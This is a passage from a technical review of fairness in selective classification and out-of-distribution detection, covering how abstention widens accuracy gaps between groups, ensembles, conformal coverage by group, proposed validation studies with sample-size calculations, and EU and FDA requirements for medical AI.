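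Jones and colleagues judge how much of this is unfair by comparing each classifier with a group-agnostic reference. The reference keeps as many correct and wrong answers as the classifier does, but chooses them at random from all the correct answers and all the wrong ones. In the example above, it would keep 835 of the 925 correct answers and 40 of the 75 wrong ones. Group B would keep about 63 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, an accuracy of 80% instead of 61.5%. The reference can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are correct. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference for the worst group.

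### Confident errors and the margin distribution

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. For two classes, they define confidence as half the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the accuracy on the remaining cases is

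$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

The table applies this formula to three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at $\tau = 1$ | Share answered at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for symmetric margin distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning the logarithm of $F$ is concave below the mean. Bell curves meet this condition. As the threshold rises, a group's accuracy never falls if it starts at 50% or more, and never rises if it starts below 50%. The celebrity photographs fit this result, because the classifier was right less than half the time for the worst group.

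Group B started at 70%, so abstention would have raised its accuracy if its margins had been bell-shaped. Its accuracy fell because the margins were lopsided, with 25 of its 30 errors confident enough to pass the threshold. The worst groups in the bird and X-ray datasets had similarly lopsided margins. Their accuracy started above 50%, rose and then fell. Jones and colleagues leave open what determines the shape of the accuracy curve in such cases.

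The theory also shows why gaps can widen when every group improves. Let $f_A(0)$ and $f_B(0)$ be the densities of the two groups' margins at zero, which determine whom the classifier abstains on first. If B is to do at least as well as under the group-agnostic reference at every threshold, then

$$\frac{f_A(0)}{f_B(0)} \leq \frac{\text{error rate of A}}{\text{error rate of B}}$$

If the error rates are 5% for A and 30% for B, the first abstentions must fall on members of B at at least six times the rate for A. A developer who wants to protect B's accuracy therefore has to accept many more referrals from B. If the two groups' distributions have the same log-concave shape and B's is only shifted to the left, B never does better than the reference. The X-ray dataset came close to this case.

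### Equal coverage and the choice of score

A developer could instead aim for equal coverage, where the classifier answers the same share of each group. In the example, it answers 90% of A and 65% of B. The coverage gap is the overall coverage (87.5%) minus that of the least-answered group (65%), or 22.5 points. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, show that a single threshold gives equal coverage wherever it is set only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. They tested two scores, the maximum logit and the difference between the two largest logits, on three vision-language models, including two versions of CLIP.

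The table shows results at a target coverage of 80%. The groups are combinations of bird type and background in the first dataset and six kinds of surroundings in the second, so none are groups of people.

| | Birds | Everyday categories |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap with the logit difference | 13 to 22 points | 6 to 10 points |
| Change in the gap with the maximum logit | −9 to −18 points | +0.3 to −4.3 points |
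| Change in overall error rate | +1.5 to +2.3 points | +3.9 to +4.3 points |
| Change in the worst group's error rate | No clear change | +5.4 to +6.6 points |

On the bird dataset, switching to the maximum logit made coverage much more even across groups, with a modest loss in performance. On the other dataset, the loss was larger and coverage became only slightly more even or did not improve. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to any score narrows the coverage gap, because it makes abstention partly random. For one of the CLIP models on the second dataset, a noisy version of the logit difference did at least as well as the maximum logit on both gap and error. A developer who reports a smaller gap should therefore check that adding noise would not have achieved the same result.

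*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that its three models, which make predictions about pupils' learning, abstained at similar rates for every gender, on 19% to 22% of cases. Abstention rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

Small subgroups are at particular risk, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), because there is little evidence about them and so confidence is low. The paper proposes deciding these cases using evidence about the broader group. This avoids needless referrals if the subgroup resembles the broader group, but otherwise it repeats the error of the pooled hospital model, which confidently estimated group B's risk at 10.2% instead of 30%.

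### Training for groups and the sufficiency criterion

Since gaps in accuracy tend to grow under abstention, one remedy is to close them beforehand. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains the network to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \max_g\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) \mid g\right]$$

The resulting networks had similar accuracy and similar margin distributions across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on all five datasets, at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The developer needs a group label for each training example, but the finished classifier does not use group labels.

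Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, instead place a condition on the features. Sufficiency requires that once the features $\Phi(x)$ are known, group membership $D$ says nothing more about the label:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(x), D = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(x), D = b)$$

With such features, a developer can build a score that is calibrated within each group, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disease in both A and B. Lee, Bu and colleagues prove that accuracy and precision then rise in every group as the confidence threshold rises. The least confident answers in each group are also its least accurate, which rules out what happened to group B.

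Exact sufficiency is hard to achieve, so they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min\; \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, I(Y; D \mid \Phi(X))$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much group membership would still add to the prediction. The method estimates $I$ by training a separate classifier for each group on the shared features. The penalty is high when the classifier for a person's own group predicts better than a randomly chosen group's classifier. This reportedly reduced disparities on four datasets. The method needs group labels in training and enough examples to fit each group's classifier, which would be difficult with only 100 records from group B. The proof also covers only exact calibration.

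Ordinary training sometimes comes close to sufficiency without a penalty term. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proves that a model is nearly calibrated within groups if its loss is close to that of the best possible predictor that knows group membership. The loss may not get that close when group membership affects the label but the inputs do not reveal it, as in the pooled hospital model.

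Sufficiency does not make groups equally accurate. If most of group A's accepted scores are near 0.95 and most of group B's are near 0.8, both groups' scores can be perfectly calibrated, yet A's positive predictions will be right more often. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, presented at a 2026 conference, makes this point about thresholds in general. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) adds that sufficiency does not limit errors, and proposes controlling the error rate among decided cases separately for each group. If the classifier handles a group badly, such a limit could mean referring most of that group's members.

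### Which groups ensembles help

Two studies from 2025 reach apparently opposite conclusions about deep ensembles. Both examine the averaged predictions without abstention. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and group. Ensembling improved performance in every case but often widened gaps between groups.

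In the clearest case, the networks judged from photographs whether people were 40 or older. The ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than its average member, but the gap between men and women in how often they received the positive prediction also grew by 2.2 points, and the gap in true-positive rates grew by 1.7. The effect was smaller on chest X-rays, where the gap in true-positive rates between age groups grew by 0.8 points. A few gaps shrank, such as the one between age groups when the networks classified gender.

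Schweighofer and colleagues trace the effect to differences in how much the members disagree. If member $m$ gives the true label a probability of $p_m$, the diversity of $M$ members is

$$\text{DIV} = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log p_m$$

Two ensemble members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 have a diversity of 0.14, while two that both have 0.6 have none, so averaging them gains nothing. Researchers tested this explanation with inputs built from pictures of shirts and T-shirts. One group's inputs contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment, and the other's the same picture twice. Members disagreed more about the first group because they could rely on different pictures. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% but widened the gap in true-positive rates between the groups from 8.0 to 13.3 percentage points.

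Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles narrow performance gaps between groups. In a simulation with few men and many wrong labels for women, the accuracy gap fell from 1.9 points to almost zero as they added networks. On photographs of celebrities, an ensemble of 20 networks improved accuracy by 1.5 points for men, the group with lower accuracy, and by 0.7 points for women. On chest X-rays, performance was initially lower for women but improved enough to exceed that for men, and the gap was smallest with only three networks.

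The studies disagree partly because they measure different gaps. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. An ensemble correctly identifies four more sick patients in the group that had higher accuracy, and five more healthy patients in the other. Accuracy rises by 2 points in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so the accuracy gap narrows, but the gap in true-positive rates shifts by four points in favour of the first group. Similarly, in the age task, the true-positive rate rose only for men and false positives fell more for women.

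The training data also differed. Claucich and colleagues balanced their datasets by label and sex, then highlighted the ratios of men to women that gave good results, such as 80% men for the celebrity photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues did not choose the mix of groups this way. Developers can't assume that an ensemble will help the weaker group, and should measure true-positive rates as well as accuracy.

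Schweighofer and colleagues could undo the harm by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group. On the age task, this brought the ensemble's gap between men and women back to the level of a single network without losing accuracy. It worked less well on photographs from another source, and it requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Neither study tested disagreement as a reason to abstain. If ensemble members disagree more about one group, abstaining when disagreement is high would probably refer that group more often, whether or not predictions for that group are less accurate.

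### Abstention and gaps in outcomes

A method can reduce errors without making outcomes more equal. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) compared methods on five classification datasets common in fairness research. It used gradient-boosted trees, so the results may not carry over to deep networks. The table shows results for predicting income from US survey data. The outcome gap is the difference between groups in how often they receive a positive prediction.

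| Method | People answered | Error rate | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 22% | 18 points |
| Random abstention | 88% | 22% | 17 points |
| Abstention by ensemble disagreement | 89% | 20% | 19 points |
| Abstention by predicted probability | 83% | 18% | 19 points |
| Thresholds chosen to equalise outcomes | 100% | 23% | 3 points |

Abstention reduced errors but changed the outcome gap by no more than the variation between runs. Across the datasets, its effect on the gap was about as unpredictable as that of random abstention. This is expected, because abstention removes predictions near 50% and leaves the others unchanged. The last method, which targets the gap directly, nearly closed it but raised the error by one point.

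Whether the outcome gap matters depends on the decision. A lender may have to explain why one group gets fewer loans. In diagnosis, a group with more disease should receive more positive predictions, and equalising the rates across groups would cause errors.

### People flagged for being rare

OOD scores raise a further concern because they respond to rarity itself. *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) discusses outlier detection, which searches a dataset for unusual cases, often to find fraud or other risks. Members of a social minority are rare in the data, so the detector may flag them even if they are no more likely to have done anything wrong.

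This effect can be strong. Suppose that a harmless feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 in group A and 3 in group B, and that a detector flags the 5% of people farthest from the overall average. It flags 5% of each group if they are equal in size, but about 44% of B and 0.6% of A if B is a tenth of the population, because the overall average is then close to A's. In a simulation by Shekhar and colleagues, the smaller group's scores and flag rate also rose as the groups became more unequal.

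They warn that this leads to over-policing of the minority and, because inspectors have limited time, under-policing of everyone else. The pattern can also reinforce itself. If investigators mostly check group B, they will find most of their cases there, and a classifier trained on those cases will learn to flag members of B.

FairOD, a method by Shekhar and colleagues, trains the detector to flag the same share of each group. Because a detector could do this by flagging people at random, FairOD also keeps the original detector's ranking within each group. It uses group membership only in training. Shekhar and colleagues report that detection stayed about as good as before and sometimes improved. They also prove that if a detector does better than random and flags both groups at equal rates, then in at least one group the share of true cases among flagged people must exceed the group's real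 rate. Anyone who treats the flagged people as a representative sample will then overestimate that group's risk.

The fairness claim relies on members of a small group getting higher scores. FairOD treats this as a fault, because a higher score can lead to them being investigated.

### When a flag helps and when it burdens

The opening example also shows that review leaves a group better off only if reviewers are right more often than the classifier would have been on the referred cases. The classifier would have correctly diagnosed 86% of the patients it refers from group B and 67% of those from group A. If doctors correctly diagnose 95% of the referred patients, the share of all B's patients with a correct diagnosis rises from 70% to 73%, even though B's accepted answers became less accurate. Doctors who are equally accurate for both groups can still help one and harm the other: if they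 correctly diagnose only 80% of referred patients, B's share falls from 70% to 68%, while A's rises from 95% to 96%.

The referred patients also have to wait. If a referral takes six weeks, the average delay is 2.1 weeks per person in group B and 0.6 weeks in group A. Of the 35 people waiting in B, 30 would have had a correct answer immediately.

| Person flagged | What a reviewer can learn | Cost of a needless flag |
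|---|---|---|
| Patient with an unusual mole | The diagnosis, from a biopsy | A wait and perhaps a minor procedure |
| Loan applicant | More about the applicant's finances, but not whether they will repay | Delay or refusal |
| Person making an insurance claim | Whether the claim is genuine | Investigation and suspicion |

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines lending and predictions of reoffending, where neither the model nor a human reviewer can look up the true outcome because it lies in the future. Sending uncertain cases to a person creates two tracks. Some applicants get a fast, consistent decision, while others wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgement. If the model is less certain about an under-represented group, members of that group will be on the second track more often.

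Some of that uncertainty may be a correctable mistake. Suppose a lender flags predictions with an entropy above 0.9 bits, which covers probabilities between about 32% and 68%. If 75% of a group's applicants with a certain profile repay but the model gives them a 65% chance, the lender flags all of them. With a well-calibrated model, it would flag none.

Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction with showing it with a warning. They call the second approach selective friction. They argue that both could be unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom, but they consider the warning legally safer because the decision-maker still sees the prediction, which makes the warning more likely to count as proportionate under the Equality Act 2010. They leave open whether a warning leads to better decisions. In the blood-cell study described earlier, experts accepted many wrong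 predictions even when they could see an uncertainty score.

An institution may also misuse the flag. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of strategic abstention, in which an institution cites uncertainty to defer people it would prefer not to serve. A refusal that looks like caution is hard to challenge unless the institution publishes its abstention rate for each group and what happened to the people it deferred.

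### Conformal coverage for each group

Conformal prediction's usual guarantee averages over all patients, so coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right diagnosis, can be much lower in a small group. Group-wise conformal prediction avoids this by computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases:

$$\hat q_k = \text{the } \lceil (1-\alpha)(n_k + 1) \rceil\text{-th smallest score in group } k$$

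Here $n_k$ is the number of calibration cases in group $k$ and $\alpha$ is the allowed miss rate. The 90% guarantee then holds within each group if future patients in that group are exchangeable with its calibration cases.

Small groups make this difficult. With a miss rate of 10% and fewer than nine calibration cases, no threshold is high enough, so the set has to include every diagnosis. With 19 cases, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 999 cases. A hospital with 19 patients from a group could therefore easily end up with 80% coverage for them.

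Raising coverage for a group that the classifier handles badly means giving its members larger prediction sets. If the clinic refers everyone whose set contains more than one diagnosis, more of that group's patients will have to wait. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found this trade-off in hospital records, where several existing methods improved coverage for sensitive groups but often produced much larger sets.

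Their own method needs no group labels. It starts from the idea that a given nonconformity score means different things for different patients. A score of 0.85 for the true diagnosis might be exceptional among clear photographs of moles but common among blurred ones. The method learns a small number of typical score distributions $F_1, \dots, F_K$ and, for each patient, a set of weights $w_k(x)$ that add up to one. Together they estimate how scores are distributed for patients like this one:

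$$\hat F(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, F_k(s)$$

The developer uses the estimated score distributions to convert each calibration score into a percentile, then finds a single percentile threshold in the usual way. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose percentile is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is the 90th percentile and a score of 0.85 is at the 95th percentile for one patient and the 70th for another, the method excludes that diagnosis for the first patient and includes it for the second. The distributions are estimated from all patients, so the developer does not have to calculate a separate threshold from a small group's data alone.

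Zhong and colleagues prove that the method keeps the usual 90% coverage guarantee for the whole population. Coverage would also be equal in every subgroup if the estimated distributions were exact, but estimates from finite data are only approximate. In their experiments, the method consistently narrowed the coverage gaps between subgroups, and its prediction sets were smaller than those of existing methods or about the same size.

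The weights depend on what the network can detect in the input. If group B's patients look just like group A's but have a different rate of disease, both groups receive the same weights and percentiles, and the method cannot correct group B's coverage. A hospital would need group labels and diagnoses for at least a sample of patients to detect the problem.

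## Studies that would support the safety and fairness claims

Each step in the two claims needs its own study because one step can succeed while the next fails. Researchers should decide before each study which result would count against the claim. The table lists three studies for the safety claim.

| Step | Comparison | Outcome | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises on unfamiliar inputs | OOD score, softmax confidence and a metadata check, on OOD sources that nobody used for tuning | Share of unfamiliar inputs caught at a fixed threshold | The OOD score catches no more than the simpler checks |
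| The threshold catches harmful errors | The same checks at the same referral rate, on consecutive patients | Share of harmful errors caught | Most harmful errors pass, or softmax confidence catches as many |
| People act well on the flag | Clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without flags | Harmful decisions, needless referrals and delay | Harmful decisions are as common with flags as without |

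### Unfamiliar inputs from new sources

The developer should finalise the classifier, score and threshold before an outside team chooses the unfamiliar inputs. Testing on held-back images from an OOD source used in tuning is not enough, because a fitted detector may have learned to recognise that source, as Lee and Kang found. For the skin classifier, the team could collect four kinds of image.

| | Camera used in training | New camera |
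|---|---|---|
| Listed diagnosis | Should pass | Should pass if the classifier is still accurate |
| Unlisted diagnosis | Should be flagged | Should be flagged |

Images of unlisted diseases taken with a familiar camera are the most informative, because the detector cannot identify them from the camera alone. A metadata check on the camera model could flag every image from a new camera, but it would flag none from a familiar one. An OOD score is worth adding if, at the same false-alarm rate, it catches unlisted diseases in familiar-camera images that softmax confidence misses.

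The number of diseases matters as well as the number of images. Suppose a detector's catch rate varies between unlisted diseases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With five diseases, the 95% interval for its average catch rate extends about 25 points either side of the estimate, even with thousands of images of each disease. With 30 diseases, it extends about 7 points. Benchmarks typically use about five OOD datasets, so their results are weak evidence of how a detector will do on a new one.

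### Harmful errors at the clinic

A detector that passes this test may still miss most harmful errors, since many of them occur on familiar inputs. The second study therefore follows consecutive patients at the clinic that will use the classifier. Researchers set the threshold using data from earlier patients and keep it fixed during the study. Bennett and colleagues point out that setting a threshold requires examples of both failures and successes from the intended site.

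The definition of a failure should also be the same when setting the thresholds and when testing them. In the liver study, the thresholds were based on one radiologist's labels, but failures in the test were defined by majority vote. That radiologist would have failed 10% of the internal test outlines, while the majority vote failed only 3%.

Failures are rare, so the study has to be large. Estimating a catch rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 failures. If 3% of cases fail, that means labelling about 4,600 cases. The external liver test had only five failures, so the 95% interval for the softmax score's AUROC was wide, from 0.31 to 0.95.

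Comparing two scores is easier because researchers can apply both to the same failures. If one score catches a share $\delta$ more of the failures than the other, and the two disagree on a share $d$ of them, the number of failures needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If an OOD score catches 80% of failures, softmax confidence catches 70%, and they disagree on 20%, the study needs about 155 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power). This assumes a test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the two methods catch failures equally often.

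Experts can estimate the share of errors a detector catches by checking all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest, rather than diagnosing every patient. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 patients and the experts find 40 errors among them. They also check 1,000 of the 9,500 unflagged patients and find 8 errors, which suggests about 76 among all 9,500. The detector would have caught about 34% of the errors. Because this estimate is based on only 8 errors in the unflagged sample, the true share could plausibly be between 21% and 55%.

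### A trial of decisions with and without flags

A reader study is a sensible first test of whether flags improve decisions. Clinicians diagnose stored images with and without the flags, and researchers compare the results. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, describes reader studies as the usual main test for AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images. Researchers can include many unfamiliar cases, so the study needs fewer images. But a doctor who sees an unlisted disease in every fourth image will probably be more alert than a doctor who sees one once a month.

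A prospective trial avoids this problem by following real patients. It should have three arms: clinicians see the classifier's diagnosis with no flag, with a flag based on softmax confidence, or with a flag based on the OOD score. The two kinds of flag should appear equally often, since referring more patients could reduce errors whichever score is used. Researchers should also count harmful decisions among unflagged patients separately, because clinicians who rely on flags could be less careful when they don't see one.

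If harmful decisions occur at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two arms, the number of patients needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{7.85\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 7.85 again corresponds to 80% power at the 5% level. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2% takes about 3,800 patients per arm.

OOD detection alone may not produce a fall that large. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs were OOD and the detector caught 40% of them. Even if every catch prevented a harmful decision, the rate of such decisions would fall only from 3% to 2.6%. A trial would need about 27,000 patients per arm to detect that difference. A flag that also catches errors on familiar inputs could have a larger effect.

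The trial should assign whole clinicians to an arm, because someone who sees flags for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, which increases the required number by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many patients. Researchers might therefore run it first in specialist clinics, where unlisted diseases are more common, and use reader studies elsewhere.

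Simulators allow a similar comparison for driving and aviation. Researchers could randomly assign pilots to land with or without a monitor on the runway-finding network, and measure unsafe landings, unnecessary go-arounds and response times. The simulated monitor should raise false alarms as often as the real one, or the pilots will trust it more than they would in real flights.

### Removing a group from training in steps

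The fairness claim needs four further studies.

| Step | Comparison | Outcome | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score follows missing data | Networks trained with progressively fewer examples of one group | The group's average score and error rate | The error rate rises but the score does not |
| Flags fall on errors in every group | Groups at one fixed threshold | False-flag and missed-error rates | One group has more false flags and more missed errors |
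| The score adds to an ordinary audit | Groups chosen by score, by size or by error rate | Number of badly served groups found | The simpler methods find the same groups at no greater cost |
| Data collected because of flags help | Retraining on flagged, randomly chosen or audit-chosen cases | The group's error rate | Flagged cases help no more than random ones |

The first study starts with a group that has plenty of data. Researchers train separate classifiers on all, 50%, 25%, 10%, 1% and none of the group's examples. They replace the removed examples with examples from other groups to keep the training set the same size, and they keep the mix of diagnoses constant. They then test every classifier on the same patients from the original group.

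If the group's score and error rate both rise as its examples are removed, the result supports the fairness claim. If only the error rate rises, the network is applying other groups' patterns to this one with high confidence, as the pooled hospital model did. If only the score rises, flagging the group's cases would withhold correct diagnoses without revealing a harmful gap. As a control, researchers should repeat the experiment while removing the same number of examples at random from all groups. If the score rises by a similar amount, it is responding to something other than the missing group.

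Each step requires several training runs, because results vary with the random start. Detecting a change as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 16 runs at each step, or 96 for all six steps. This is feasible for a small image classifier but could take a lot of compute for a large one.

Researchers should also remove combinations of attributes from the training data. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) describes a model trained on three of the four combinations of two features, and asks whether the fourth should count as OOD if the model performs well on it. For example, a skin classifier might have trained on moles on light and dark skin, but on melanomas only on light skin. It would have seen both dark skin and melanoma, so the score might stay low for melanomas on dark skin. Valentin proposes testing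 for this by withholding random combinations from training.

Even a clear result would not prove that a particular group's high score comes from missing examples, because a group with few examples in real data may also differ in its hospitals, scanners or symptoms.

### False flags and missed errors by group

A group's overall flag rate does not reveal whether the flags are useful. A false-flag rate is the share of the classifier's correct answers that the threshold removes, and a missed-error rate is the share of its wrong answers that pass. The earlier example of abstention in two groups gives these rates:

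| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 10% | 35% |
| False-flag rate | 7% | 43% |
| Missed-error rate | 33% | 83% |

More of group B's correct answers are flagged and more of its wrong answers are left unflagged, so the group's high flag rate does not give its members extra protection.

The formula for the trial also gives the numbers needed to compare groups. For a flag rate of 5% in one group and 10% in the other, it gives

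$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

people per group. The last two rows below use the smallest and largest gaps in sensitivity (the share of sick patients a classifier detects) that Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, found in peer-reviewed studies of chest X-rays. They assume a sensitivity of 80% in the better-served group.

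| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Flag rate of 5% or 10% | 430 patients |
| Flag rate of 5% or 7.5% | 1,470 patients |
| Missed-error rate of 40% or 60% | 95 wrong answers |
| Sensitivity of 80% or 73.8% | 720 sick patients |
| Sensitivity of 80% or 51.9% | 41 sick patients |

If the classifier is wrong for 10% of patients, a hospital would need to label 950 patients in each group to find 95 wrong answers per group. More patients from a large group cannot fully make up for a shortage in a small one. If group A's flag rate were 5% and the hospital had only 100 patients from group B, it could reliably detect a difference only if B's flag rate were about 15% or more, no matter how many patients it had from group A.

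Comparing AUROCs takes many unfamiliar cases too. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error of an AUROC $A$. When there are $n$ unfamiliar images and many familiar ones, it simplifies to

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}$$

With an AUROC of 0.86 and 10 unfamiliar images, the standard error is 0.075 and the 95% interval extends about 0.15 either way. The smallest comparisons in the dermatology study by Kim and colleagues were this size. With only 10 familiar images of dark skin as well, the full formula gives an interval of about 0.17 either way. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would take about 86 unfamiliar images and many familiar ones from the same group.

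Alluhaibi cites a meta-analysis in which skin diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.82 on darker skin. Detecting a gap of that size in OOD detection would take about 180 unfamiliar images for each skin-tone group. Public dermatology datasets may not have that many for darker skin, so researchers might have to collect more before testing the claim.

### Comparison with an ordinary audit

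An ordinary audit measures each group's error rate directly and needs about 200 diagnosed patients per group to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%. The uncertainty score has to offer an advantage over this audit, such as an earlier warning or a lower cost.

Researchers at a hospital with complete records could test whether uncertainty scores identify the groups a classifier serves badly. One team would see only the uncertainty scores and patients' groups, and would choose the groups that seem to need more data. A second team would choose the smallest groups. A third would receive 200 diagnoses from each group and choose the groups with the highest error rates. The full records would then show which groups the classifier served badly. If the first team did no better than the second, the hospital could choose groups by size instead of by uncertainty scores.

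To test the score for hospitals without group records, researchers could hide group records from the first team. The team would look for patterns among the individual patients with high scores, and researchers could then reveal the records to check its findings. This version of the study should also compare the score with the clustering methods described earlier.

Either kind of audit also has to continue after deployment. A hospital that compares two groups every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent, so it needs a method that controls false alarms over the whole period. Alluhaibi found that only 7 of 87 publications on bias in diagnostic AI described monitoring for fairness after deployment. The review included methodological papers and other reviews, so this is not an estimate of how many hospitals monitor fairness. It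 also found that studies often omit the size of each group, which readers need to judge how precise a comparison is.

### Collecting data because of a flag

The last study tests whether acting on a high uncertainty score helps. Researchers can set aside part of a large archive and treat it as data that the hospital has not yet collected. They then choose three sets of the same size from it, say 500 cases each: the cases with the highest uncertainty, random cases, and cases from the groups that an ordinary audit selected. They retrain the classifier on each set and compare its error rates on the same test patients.

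Testing the old and new classifiers on the same patients reduces the number needed. Suppose retraining lowers group B's error rate from 30% to 20% by correcting the answers for 15% of patients and introducing errors for 5%. The paired formula gives 155 test patients from group B, compared with about 290 per classifier if the two were tested on different patients. Researchers should also check that results for other groups do not get worse.

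The flagged cases may not help if many of them are blurred photographs or cases that experts cannot agree on. An archive also includes only people who came to the hospital, so a successful simulation should be followed by actual data collection. If the score then falls for the group but the error rate does not, the new data have made the classifier more confident but no more accurate.

### European requirements

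The EU's AI Act requires some of this evidence, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices. Companies may keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

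Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must look for and correct biases in their data and monitor their systems after sale. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy and robustness.

None of these provisions mentions OOD detection. The closest passage is Recital 75, which illustrates robustness with a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. An OOD score could trigger such a mechanism, but so could a metadata check. Article 14 also does not require a trial of whether oversight improves decisions.

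The omnibus makes an ordinary fairness audit easier because its new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems, and users such as hospitals, to process sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias. They may do so only with safeguards, when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be effective. If uncertainty scores could reveal bias without group records, they might weaken the case for using sensitive data, which is another reason to compare them with ordinary audits.

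Important details are still missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Act's timetable updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, with an optional template for companies. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices where existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

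### US requirements for medical devices

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The recommendations are not binding, but they cover several of the studies above in more detail than the European rules do.

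The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers should keep the test data away from the people who build the model, set the success criteria in advance and explain how they chose any threshold. Where a device supports a human decision, the FDA suggests considering how well the person and the device perform together. Following these recommendations would also make for a good test of an OOD detector.

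The FDA recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site and equipment, and reporting them for each threshold that users can select. A subgroup needs enough patients for adequate statistical power only if the company makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, the company should include "reasonable numbers of patients" for the results to be meaningful. A company could therefore meet this recommendation with 100 patients from a group, although it would need about 430 to detect a flag rate of 10% instead of 5%.

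The guidance also includes a simple alternative to an uncertainty score for rare conditions. The FDA suggests that a device's labelling could warn users if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, so that they know this when the model predicts that form. For the skin classifier, such a warning could accompany every diagnosis of a vascular lesion, but users would not see it if the classifier mistook a vascular lesion for a mole.

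The FDA recommends monitoring devices for changes in performance and for possible causes, including shifts in the input data, patient demographics and user behaviour. It does not generally require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission, which is for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It may require a plan for new types of device, or as a condition of approval for devices in the stricter premarket approval process.

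The sections on data, validation and monitoring do not mention OOD detection. A developer who used it would still have to describe it, because the FDA asks for details of any algorithm that checks the quality of input data. But a developer can follow these sections without testing how the classifier responds to a disease that is not one of its classes.

### Aviation and road vehicles

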